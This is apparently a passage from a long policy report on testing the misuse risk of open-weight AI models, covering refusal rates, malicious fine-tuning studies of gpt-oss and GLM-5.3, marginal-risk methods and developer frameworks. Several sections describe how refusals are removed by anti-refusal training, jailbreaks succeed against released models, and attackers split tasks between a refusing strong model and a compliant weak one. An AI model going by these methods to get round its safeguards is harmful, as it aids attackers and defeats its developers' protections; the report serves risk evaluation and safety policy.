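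Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, both as released and with its refusals removed, which allows a more direct comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the released version refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. After modification it refused only 6% of them, and a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash refused 14%. GLM-5.3 therefore looked as safe as a closed model on the ordinary refusal test, but its score did not indicate how the modified copy would behave.

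The released version was not very robust either. Two techniques that did not change the weights got past its refusals in 64% and 92% of Anthropic's tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques succeeded 64% to 100% of the time overall, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Other researchers can check the GLM-5.3 results on the published weights, but they need Anthropic's service to check the Claude results.

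None of these figures measures how much damage a modified model could help someone do. To estimate this, testers measure what the model can do after malicious fine-tuning.

### Whether refusals still stop some attackers

A model's default behaviour still matters, whatever the results from modified versions. Some attackers will not know that copies without safeguards exist, and others will give up after a refusal or spend days looking for a way around it. The delay can matter because the attacker may calm down or attract attention. Developers can also try to make safeguards harder to remove, which would leave more attackers with the default version.

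The importance of default behaviour depends on how many attackers switch to a modified copy. Let m be the share who switch, p₁ their chance of success, and p₀ the chance for those who keep the released version. Across all attackers, the average chance of success is

m × p₁ + (1 − m) × p₀

As an invented example, suppose p₁ is 5% and better refusals cut p₀ from 2% to 1%. If one attacker in ten switches, the average falls from 2.3% to 1.4%. If nine in ten switch, it falls only from 4.7% to 4.6%. A refusal test measures something that affects p₀ but gives no information about m.

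The supply of ready-made copies without refusals suggests that m could be high. Tom's Hardware points out that running a modified GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. But the original is just as demanding, so hardware deters people from switching only if they can use the official version cheaply through a hosted service and cannot find one without refusals on similar terms.

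Hosting companies and model-sharing platforms hold some of the data needed to answer this question. They could compare how many people use copies with the safeguards removed and how many use the originals, although download counts would not separate attackers from researchers or curious users. A company that runs a chatbot could also measure how often users who are refused a clearly dangerous request stop asking, reword it or leave, but it could not see where they went afterwards.

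Records of real attacks would be more direct evidence. Tech Against Terrorism has documented more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. If investigators recorded whether each person used an ordinary product or a model with its safeguards removed, and what happened after any refusal, researchers could estimate how often default behaviour made a difference. The estimate would probably overstate how often refusals help, because someone who runs a private copy offline leaves no company logs for investigators to find.

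Researchers could measure the delay directly by giving novices a harmless task that the released model had been trained to refuse, then randomly assigning them to the released model, a copy with the refusals removed, or no model. People in the first group would be allowed to look for a way around the refusals, including by finding a copy without them. If they finished as often and as quickly as the second group, the refusals would have barely hindered them. If many gave up or took weeks longer, the misuse specification for unskilled attackers should include default behaviour, even if an expert could remove the model's safeguards in an afternoon.

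## Testing the most capable version an attacker could train

An expert who has removed a model's refusals can keep training it. Specialist data or practice with new tools may make the model better at a harmful task than it was at release. Some researchers therefore want developers to try this themselves, in private, and consider the result before releasing the weights. Tse and colleagues call such tests a necessary step before an open release.

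Because few attackers can retrain a large model, a developer may not test what they could do by retraining it. When Meta assessed Code World Model, an open-weight model it released in 2025, it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test malicious fine-tuning. Meta is probably right about most malicious users, but an amateur can download a copy that an expert has already altered, which Meta's assessment did not cover.

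Whether the expert would share the copy depends on the alteration. Hobbyists openly upload models with their refusals removed, but a group that had spent a million dollars training a weapons assistant would have good reason to keep it secret. A more capable copy may be more likely to come from a legitimate company, which could train a model intensively on biology for drug research and publish it without realising that the training had also made it more useful for planning an attack.

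### The attacker OpenAI assumed

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who ran the test, describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

The imagined attacker understands machine learning, has good software for training models, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This limit is sensible because a group that could build such a model would gain little from OpenAI's.

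Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse open weights into four tiers, and OpenAI's attacker belongs near the top. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain the whole model. Well-resourced actors also have their own data, plus money and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

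OpenAI simulated an attacker by training a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model with its own best reinforcement learning methods. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training strengthens behaviour that scores well. OpenAI covered biology and hacking but not AI self-improvement, the third danger it tracks, because it judged gpt-oss to be far from a worrying level there.

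### Removing refusals and adding skill

Wallace and colleagues tried two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. In one, anti-refusal training, they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model still scored about as well as before on tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Jailbreaks, by contrast, can make a model's answers less useful, as they did in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2.

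Capability training is meant to make the model better at the harmful task itself. The team trained one copy of gpt-oss to answer biology questions using a web browser, and another to solve hacking puzzles using a command line. An attacker could also get such a copy by accident or from someone who meant no harm, since training a model in ordinary science or computer security improves some of the same skills.

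The team compared the retrained copies with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that anyone could already download. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial tool reportedly built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much a browser would help an existing open model.

The closed-weight comparison was OpenAI's o3. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent an attacker who jailbreaks a closed model or splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which it considers a model able to significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. If the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, OpenAI had some reason to think gpt-oss was below High too.

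### What happened in biology

The team's four main biology tests were mostly harmless proxies. One used multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that experts seldom write down. In another, ProtocolQA, the model had to find mistakes in laboratory instructions. In a third, the model answered long written questions about biological threats, and another language model graded its answers against detailed answer keys.

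The fourth, TroubleshootingBench, was new. Biologists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used that were not available online, then described experiments that had gone wrong because of an error in one step. The model had to find the error. The final test had 52 procedures with three questions each, and 12 other experts answered one question per procedure for comparison.

Fine-tuning made the biggest difference on the long questions about threats. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer them. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than the experts, who scored about 20%. Testing only the released version would not have revealed this capability.

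On ProtocolQA, the retrained model still scored below the 80th-percentile human expert, who scored 54%, even though the team had made training data specifically for this weakness by having o3 insert errors into existing laboratory instructions. The shortfall is reassuring, since finding out why an experiment has failed is a large part of laboratory work. But it does not show that a novice using the model would fail, because the test measures the model alone.

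The retrained gpt-oss scored one percentage point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice test and lower on the other three tests. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though often by little. It was about level with Kimi K2 on the multiple-choice test and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA. On the questions about threats, its score was too close to those of the other three open-weight models to separate them. Its lead over them was statistically significant only on TroubleshootingBench, where the original gpt-oss already had a significant lead.

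SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The tests left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after SecureBio finished its analysis, so the retrained gpt-oss may not have outperformed the best open model of the time.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and the browser. Removing refusals is much cheaper than a seven-figure training run, and a browser is an ordinary tool, so an attacker with a far smaller budget might get much of the same benefit. The large budget seems more important as an assumption about what attackers could do than as an explanation for the measured improvement.

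### What happened in hacking

The hacking tests used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieves a hidden piece of text. The team trained gpt-oss on 264 of them, including challenges written for high-school and university students, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The team let the model use the internet but blocked the websites that contained solutions, and saw no cheating.

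After training, gpt-oss scored slightly higher on professional challenges, but chance could explain the difference, and the score was still below o3's. Training helped little partly because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing also helped little. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

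The team also built five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to carry out several steps in sequence. It rated four easy and one medium. Without hints, every model scored 0% on all five, including o3. Wallace and colleagues expected a cybersecurity professional to solve all of them, but did not test this. The scores are good evidence that gpt-oss could not then run even a simple attack from start to finish by itself. They don't show whether it was better or worse than o3, because every model failed.

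Many of the failures had little to do with computer security. The model misjudged how long its tools would take, abandoned promising approaches and sometimes guessed when it should have kept working. gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to carry out long tasks, and the authors were not surprised that more hacking practice failed to fix these problems.

### Success within many attempts

A hacker who fails once may try again, so the team measured pass@k, the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves 12 of 100 challenges on its first try and another 18 within the next nine tries, its pass@1 is 12% and its pass@10 is 30%.

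The simplest way to predict pass@k treats the attempts as independent. But a model that misunderstands a puzzle will often misunderstand it again, so a tenth attempt usually adds less than a second. Wallace and colleagues allowed for this with a modified formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how much new attempts add. When α is 1, the attempts are independent. When it is smaller, they tend to repeat the same mistakes. In an invented example where p is 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of success if α is 1, but only 15% if α is 0.5. Reaching a 75% chance takes about 27 attempts in the first case and about 730 in the second.

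The team fitted this curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. They called the method naive, and as the example shows, a modest change in α can alter the estimate enormously. The formula also assumes that the model would solve every challenge given enough attempts. If some challenges require a skill it lacks, the real number could be much higher, or 75% could be out of reach.

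An attacker who searches published software for flaws on a private computer can make 367 attempts without anyone noticing, but each attempt against a company's live systems risks discovery. If every attempt had a 1% chance of raising an alarm, the attacker would get through all 367 undetected only about one time in 40. The attacker also has to recognise success. A capture-the-flag puzzle confirms it immediately, while someone following bad laboratory advice might spend weeks and scarce materials before learning that it was wrong. A high pass@k should therefore worry testers most when attempts are private and easy to check, and take little time or material.

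### How close this came to the worst case

No experiment can guarantee that it has found the worst case, even though the study's title uses the term. The team found one strong modified version of gpt-oss, and a more inventive attacker might train a stronger one. Tse and colleagues describe tampering tests as providing "tighter upper bounds" on what an attacker could extract, but this holds only if no attacker outperforms the testers. Strictly, the result is a lower bound, as is the released model's score, though it is more informative. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise says it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

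The small training sets probably made gpt-oss look less dangerous than it could be. For hacking, the team had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of zero-days, which are flaws in real software that its makers don't know about. Specialists with more time could assemble broader training sets.

The simple tools bias the result in the same direction. The team used a basic browser and command line, whereas other researchers have had better results from systems that track progress and divide the work among several models. This may be the study's most serious omission for hacking, because better surrounding software might keep a model from losing track of time or giving up too early, without any change to the weights.

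OpenAI also did not repeat pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text. It had filtered hazardous material out of that text beforehand and roughly halved the amount from several biology datasets. An attacker could put such text back, so this omission could also understate the danger. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two did about equally well on biology, which suggests that restoring the text might not bring quick gains. This evidence is indirect, because nobody restored the text and measured the result.

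The comparison with rival open models is biased in the other direction. OpenAI did not fine-tune DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, so it understated what an attacker could already do with them and overstated how much gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect most of the differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss.

These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different conclusions. If the retrained gpt-oss scored 50 and an untouched rival scored 46, better data and tools might have raised gpt-oss to 56, and the same treatment might have raised the rival to 54. The lead would shrink from 4 points to 2 even though gpt-oss had become more capable. This would reassure a developer concerned with how much a model adds to existing capabilities, but a developer with a fixed limit of 55 would have to withhold the model.

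The study probably overstates the danger from most real attackers. Few have OpenAI's training methods, and Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. It would help if developers reported results for several attacker budgets, as Libon and colleagues recommend for distillation defences. Readers could then see how much of the danger comes from an afternoon of refusal removal and how much requires a million dollars.

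### The outside review and the release decision

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise the method. One group was METR, a non-profit that evaluates the capabilities of advanced AI models. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI had asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, a deadline no real attacker would face.

The review improved the experiment. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, then retested all the models. It also added the training data with deliberate laboratory errors, which addressed METR's request for practice material closer to that test. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counts eight as implemented and another, which was urgent, as partly addressed.

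OpenAI partly addressed the recommendation to state clearly what would make a model "High". It first replied that it reaches such decisions through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of the tests, but not how far either model was from those thresholds.

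METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and let OpenAI review its account before publication. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to an unpublished draft, and METR says its conclusions did not change. METR was not asked to consider an actor with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that extensively retrains gpt-oss and then publishes the new weights. That omission matters because such a company could have no bad intentions and would have ordinary reasons to share its work.

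Wallace and colleagues concluded that, compared with the open models available in mid-2025, the release might add a small amount of biological capability and its marginal risk was small. They wrote that the findings "contributed to" OpenAI's decision to release the model, but added that the study did not settle the overall level of risk. The abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, replaces the mention of that decision in its last sentence with a statement that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

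The published evidence supports the claim of a small step beyond the open models tested, at least on these benchmarks. OpenAI published the attacker's means and the comparison models, but not what result would have stopped the release, so nobody outside the company can check whether the decision followed a rule set beforehand.

### How many developers test modified versions

In July 2025, a month before the gpt-oss release, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found little public sign that leading open-weight developers tested their models rigorously. Meta generally gave no figures for dangerous capabilities in its Llama models, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1. The "safety gap" is the increase in a model's dangerous capability when its safeguards are removed. According to Tse and colleagues, the gap grows with model size. If so, tests of the released version will understate the danger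 by more as open models get larger.

A review from RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that the situation had improved little by the following spring. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly use evaluation practices designed for closed models, which miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches and check whether developers used them for 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Developers used all four for one family and none for most of the others.

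RAND's summary labels the approaches PE1 to PE4 without describing them, and it does not name the successful family. More than half of the families met none of the four, so the shortfall must extend beyond a single demanding requirement, which would still have allowed them to meet the other three. The reviewers devised the standard themselves, so they are not neutral about it, and failing to meet it does not prove that a model is dangerous.

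Of the models Casper and colleagues reviewed, only gpt-oss came with tests of tampered versions. The AI company Thinking Machines has since published similar tests in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company fine-tuned its Inkling and Inkling-Small models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking tasks. It reports that the altered versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models.

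Thinking Machines calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but the fine-tuning it describes is closer to OpenAI's anti-refusal training. It doesn't mention a second stage of training to improve the models at biology or hacking. The result is therefore most relevant to an attacker who downloads a copy with its refusals removed, and least relevant to a professional team with its own data. The company also gives no scores, so readers must take "comparable" on trust. It had an outside organisation, FAR.AI, test for the same kinds of danger before release, but doesn't say whether FAR.AI tested the altered versions.

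Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings, more people then got access through an API, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives testers time to try malicious fine-tuning while the developer can still decide against publishing the weights. But partners can run this test only if they have the weights or a service that lets them fine-tune the model. Tse and colleagues therefore want auditors to have full access.

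Meta's Muse Glimmer is harder to assess. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released on 10 August and designed to run on the user's own equipment. The model card, reposted as *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under "Preparedness". The list does not by itself establish that Meta considered these risks in a fine-tuned copy. This matters for a model of this size because smaller models are cheaper to retrain. For Code World Model, Meta assumed that the attacker is not an expert. That assumption excludes a larger share of plausible attackers when retraining needs only a skilled developer with one machine.

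British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its weights were public. They published their assessment as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on tasks that involved attacking known kinds of software flaw, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not gain the ability to run any code it chose on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

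Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks, so removing its refusals would probably have changed its hacking scores little, as with gpt-oss. Further training in hacking might have changed them more, but the hosted model's scores cannot show whether it would have. Moonshot has since published the weights, so the institutes, or anyone else with enough computing power, can now do that training and test the result, though too late to influence the decision to release the model.

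## Measuring what a release adds to existing tools

A model's marginal risk is the risk its release adds to that from existing models and other tools. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already download.

A harm that was equally easy before a release is no reason to prevent the release. If a fraud ring succeeds 20% of the time with a free model it already has, and would succeed just as often with a new one, withholding the new model would not reduce the fraud. Hospitals and researchers, however, would lose something useful.

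However, "equally easy" has to hold for everyone who might attack. If the new model gives the same answers as the old one but runs on a laptop instead of a rented server, more people can get those answers.

### The six steps of Kapoor and colleagues

The best-known method for estimating marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted to explain why researchers kept reaching opposite conclusions from the same facts. For example, open models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, which sounds less alarming once you know that the same information is on the internet.

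"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (Kapoor et al., 2024) gives a six-step method for assessing how much risk a release adds to existing tools, and tries it on two kinds of misuse: finding software flaws automatically and making fake sexual images of real people.

The analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. This step largely overlaps with the goal and attacker model in a misuse specification. For example, hackers who look for flaws range from individuals to governments, while the people who make fake images are mostly individuals and online groups.

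The second step is to describe the risk that exists without open models. Hackers have long used automated tools to find security flaws. People made fake sexual images with Photoshop, and later with face-swapping software. By 2020, one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

Third, the analyst describes the existing defences. Companies protect their networks in layers so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, and they pay outsiders to report flaws. Social media platforms can take down fake images, although smaller or encrypted services may not.

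The fourth step is to look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with open models. But they found plenty of evidence of marginal risk from fake images. Someone can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and once they share the fine-tuned model, people with no expertise can use it.

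Fifth, the analyst considers how hard it would be to defend against the new risk. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Image models are harder to control because many run on an ordinary phone or laptop. The authors therefore saw more hope in acting against people who distribute the images or the specially adapted models.

In the last step, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. The assessment of hacking assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools than attackers, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between the two sides.

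Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for finding software flaws and considerable for fake images. The first conclusion is more than two years old and needs checking, because testers have since measured far more capable open models, including GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Those tests measured what the models can do, but the fourth step requires measuring how much better real hackers do with the models than without them.

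### What earlier studies left out

The team also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. All seven at least partly identified a threat, but four gave no evidence of marginal risk, and four did not state their uncertainties and assumptions. Three left out existing defences, and two left out the existing risk. A study of biological risk by Gopal and colleagues missed four of the six steps, the most of any study. Only the studies of voice-cloning scams and child sexual abuse material covered every step at least partly.

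An incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, as Kapoor and colleagues say, but by itself it can't show whether open models increase the risk to society. A developer who says "there is no evidence of marginal risk" may mean that someone looked and found none, or that nobody looked. Kapoor's co-authors include people from Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla AI, several of which publish or host open models, although the lead authors are academics.

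A developer cannot decide whether to publish from this method alone, because it provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits and covers only dangers that someone has already thought of. The authors acknowledge both limits and add that reducing some risks takes cooperation between companies, which an analysis cannot bring about.

### The US telecommunications agency's view

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, used the same idea in its 2024 report on open weights. The report's *Public Safety* chapter compared open models with search engines and closed models, and found the marginal risk unclear both for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

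For weapons, one reason was that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. For hacking, NTIA thought the answer probably depended on the type of attack and on what the attacker could already do. It expected the biggest near-term gain to be in phishing and other ways of deceiving people. It also suggested that some hackers might not bother to learn new tools when their old ones worked.

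One sentence in the chapter states much more firmly that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift on tasks related to these weapons compared with what was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues likewise cite two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, but such studies can easily miss a small uplift.

The firm claim is now of little use because it described the models of 2024, and NTIA itself warned that the risks might change. NTIA's more cautious conclusion has held up better, and Casper and colleagues still reached a similar one in 2026.

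### Four possible baselines

There are several reasonable baselines for what an attacker could do without the model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, describes a policy brief by some of the same researchers that suggested two baselines, closed models and older technologies. Testers also use existing open models and human experts.

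In the following invented example, a fraud ring would succeed 20% of the time with a new open model.

| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 5% | 15 points |
| Best existing open model | 18% | 2 points |
| Closed model used through a service | 22% | −2 points |
| Hired human expert | 40% | −20 points |

Comparing the model with web search measures how much help language models in general have added to what the internet offers. Part of the 15 points comes from help that earlier models already gave. The comparison made sense when few people had a capable model, and it is still useful for measuring change over a long period, but it is a poor measure of what one more release adds.

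The best existing open model is the natural baseline for measuring what a release adds. The comparison is fair only if the tester puts equal effort into both models, which OpenAI did not do when it retrained gpt-oss but not the rival models. The baseline also has to be a model the attacker can run. If the best one needs a rack of servers, a lone amateur has to use a smaller one, and a new model that fits on a laptop may add more than 2 points for that person.

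A developer can use closed models as a baseline in two ways. It can check whether another company's service already gives attackers the same help, or it can compare publishing the weights with offering the same model through its own API, which shows what openness adds. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming in the second comparison that a closed release is safe, because attackers also get around API safeguards. Monitoring may not help much against criminals looking for software flaws, because their requests can look just like a security engineer's.

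Monitoring can still change the figures. If the company running the closed model shuts out half of the fraud rings before they finish, and those rings get nothing, the closed model's 22% falls to 11%. The existing open model, at 18%, is then the rings' best alternative, and the new model adds 2 points after all.

Human expert performance is a suitable baseline only for attackers who could recruit an expert. For everyone else, the comparison shows whether the model could substitute for an expert they can't get. A model that performs half as well as an expert might look harmless in this comparison but still help an amateur more than any other source they have. Expert scores are popular partly because they are easy to collect and don't rise with each new model.

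An attacker can always ignore a new model that is worse than the alternatives, so the model's true uplift can't be negative. If an attacker uses one tool at a time, the uplift is the model's success rate minus that of the best alternative the attacker can get, or zero if the alternative is better. The tester therefore has to find out which alternatives are available, and that depends on the attacker.

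### Why only hard tasks show uplift

Attackers can also combine models. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which an attacker has access to a strong model that refuses openly harmful requests and a weak model that complies but often can't answer correctly.

They define the misuse rate, r, as the share of malicious tasks in a set, T, that the attacker completes accurately. The baseline is the rate for the weak, unguarded model on its own. The uplift is

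Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

This is ordinary uplift, calculated from the share of tasks completed instead of the chance of success. Because no rate can exceed 100%, the uplift can't exceed 1 − r_weak. If the weak model already completes 90% of the tasks, even a perfect model can add only 10 percentage points. A small uplift on easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much a strong model could help with difficult ones.

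Many safety tests have this problem. Brown and colleagues used a simple jailbreak on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a well-known set of harmful requests. Most models scored above 80%, so an attacker hardly needs a better one for requests like these.

The team therefore built a harder set, starting with 4,800 computer-generated multiple-choice questions. It kept the 1,227 on which several capable models agreed about the answer and which a safety-trained version of Claude refused. It then kept only the questions that the weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions and some on hacking. The size of that last cut suggests that a weak model can, at least some of the time, answer many of the questions that safety-trained models refuse.

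GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. An attacker who combined GPT-5 with a weak open model got 50.6% right. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 3% and 46%.

The baseline for measuring uplift is the weak model, which did about as well as guessing. If guessing gets one question in four right, GPT-5 added about 26 points, not the 49 found by subtracting 1.3 from 50.6. That is still a large gain from a model whose refusals looked nearly perfect on the direct test.

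The figure applies only to questions chosen because weak models fail them. If one in ten of a real attacker's tasks were that hard, and the strong model added nothing on the others, the average uplift would be under 3 points. But the hard task may be the one preventing the whole attack. The benchmark can't settle this because it has only 50 biology questions, which test knowledge rather than the ability to carry out tasks. The team also treated agreement between models as a sign that an answer was correct, but models can make the same mistake.

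Brown and colleagues were studying defences for closed models, so the open model was part of their baseline. A developer about to publish weights needs to consider instead how a better open model would change what attackers can do with their other tools. Suppose the fraud ring succeeds 27% of the time when it combines the best existing open and closed models. With the new open model, it succeeds 20% of the time using that model alone and 31% when combining it with the closed one. The release has added 4 percentage points, which a tester would miss by trying the new model only by itself.

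### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta wrote a strict version of the marginal test into company policy. In its first *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) described catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons, and threat scenarios that might lead to them. A model reached the "critical" level, at which Meta would stop development, if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta defined "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario would not occur without that particular model.

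Taken literally, the definition makes it easy to avoid the critical level. If two companies each have a model that could enable the same attack, an attacker could use either one, so neither model uniquely enables the attack. Each company could then cite the other's model to justify going ahead.

The 2025 framework had a second level, "high", that partly closed this gap. Meta would not release a model that provided significant uplift towards a threat scenario, even if the model did not enable the scenario. But Meta gave no figure for "significant" and left the judgement to experts and senior managers. A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *meta frontier ai framework*, found the threshold for hacking very high. One scenario required the complete takeover of a fully patched corporate network protected by the best security practices.

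On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced this policy with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The main standard is now whether a model could "substantially contribute to" a threat scenario, meaning that it would be a material factor in it. Two equally dangerous models can both meet that standard. "Uniquely enable" remains one of two ways to reach the critical level, but Meta has removed the sentence about a scenario that would not occur without the model. The hacking scenario now requires the network to have only the security typical of its kind.

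The standard is easier to meet, but the consequences of meeting it are milder. The critical level used to mean "stop" and now means "develop with mitigations". The high level used to mean "do not release" and now means "deploy with mitigations", provided that these reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". For open-weight models, the new rule for the high level may still amount to a ban on release, because Meta says it will consider attackers who can retrain the model, and few safeguards survive retraining.

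Meta also changed the baseline it uses to decide which outcomes its framework covers. Both versions cover only outcomes that are "net new", meaning that people cannot already bring them about. The 2025 version compared against existing tools and resources, so an outcome could stop qualifying once another company's model made it possible. The 2026 version prevents this by adding the words "without access to general-purpose AI". However, Meta still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, so the framework uses one baseline to choose the dangers and another to measure a model's contribution to them.

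Meta applied the marginal test when it released Code World Model. According to the report's summary, reposted by the firm OwnYourAI as *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta found no additional frontier risks "beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem" and therefore published the weights. Muse Glimmer followed under the new framework. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, puts chemical and biological risk at the lowest level, which under the new definition means the model could not substantially contribute to any of the scenarios.

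### Small steps that add up

The "current AI ecosystem" includes every model that has already passed a test like this, so the baseline rises with each release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers succeed 20% of the time with the first open model, and that each later release may add up to 3 percentage points to the best one before it. Suppose also that society would not knowingly accept a success rate above 35%. If every developer uses the full allowance, the rate after n further releases is

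20% + 3n

The fifth further release brings it to 35%, and the sixth brings it to 38%, which is above the limit even though every release passed its own test. The six releases may come from six different companies, and each developer can truthfully say that its model added only 3 points.

Steps this small are also hard to measure, which makes the problem worse in practice. With the same formula and error rates as before, testers would need about 2,900 attackers in each group to tell 23% from 20%, but only about 96 to tell 38% from 20%. A company that tests a few dozen people will probably find no significant difference at any step, and may go on finding none while the total rises by 18 points.

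Withholding the sixth model would still prevent only 3 points of harm, because the other 15 come from models that have already been released and can't be recalled. A defender of marginal risk can reasonably cite this to support one company's decision, but it is a poor argument for a rule that every company will follow, because the same reasoning would have justified each earlier release and will justify the seventh.

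One remedy is to fix the date of the baseline. Testers would compare each new model with what attackers had on, say, 1 January 2025, however many models had come out since. In the example, the sixth release would show an uplift of 18 points instead of 3, and testers could detect it with far fewer participants. Meta does something similar with its phrase about general-purpose AI when it chooses which outcomes to cover. The drawback is that the newest developer gets the blame for progress made by everyone else. The comparison also becomes more artificial each year, as it gets harder to find volunteers who work as people did before these models.

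Another remedy is a cumulative limit. Developers could keep the 3-point allowance but agree that all releases together may add no more than 15 points to the first model's 20%. The sixth release would then fail. However, someone would have to keep the running total, and competing companies would have to measure uplift the same way. Errors would also build up, so if each estimate were typically off by 1 point in a random direction, the sum of six would typically be off by about 2.4. Comparing the newest model directly with the first would be more accurate. A shared allowance also rewards whoever releases first, which could encourage companies to rush.

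The example also leaves out defences, which Kapoor and colleagues cover in their fifth step. If banks improved their checks enough to stop a third of the frauds that now succeed, the 38% would fall to about 25%, and the sixth release would be within the limit again. But defences don't always keep up. Kapoor and colleagues warn that AI-generated child abuse material may overwhelm the police. A developer who counts on better defences should say which ones and when they will be in place, since the weights will be available from the day of release.

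Both remedies depend on a limit for how much success is tolerable, which the marginal test can't supply. In the example, someone had to choose that limit, which was 35%.

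## Setting fixed danger limits for all capable models

A test of marginal risk measures how much danger a release adds, but it doesn't set a limit on how much is acceptable. Some developers and researchers set that limit in advance with an absolute threshold, a fixed level of dangerous capability that does not depend on what other models can do. They hold that a developer whose model reaches the threshold should keep the weights private, even if a rival has already published a similar model, unless something else will stop attackers from using the weights.

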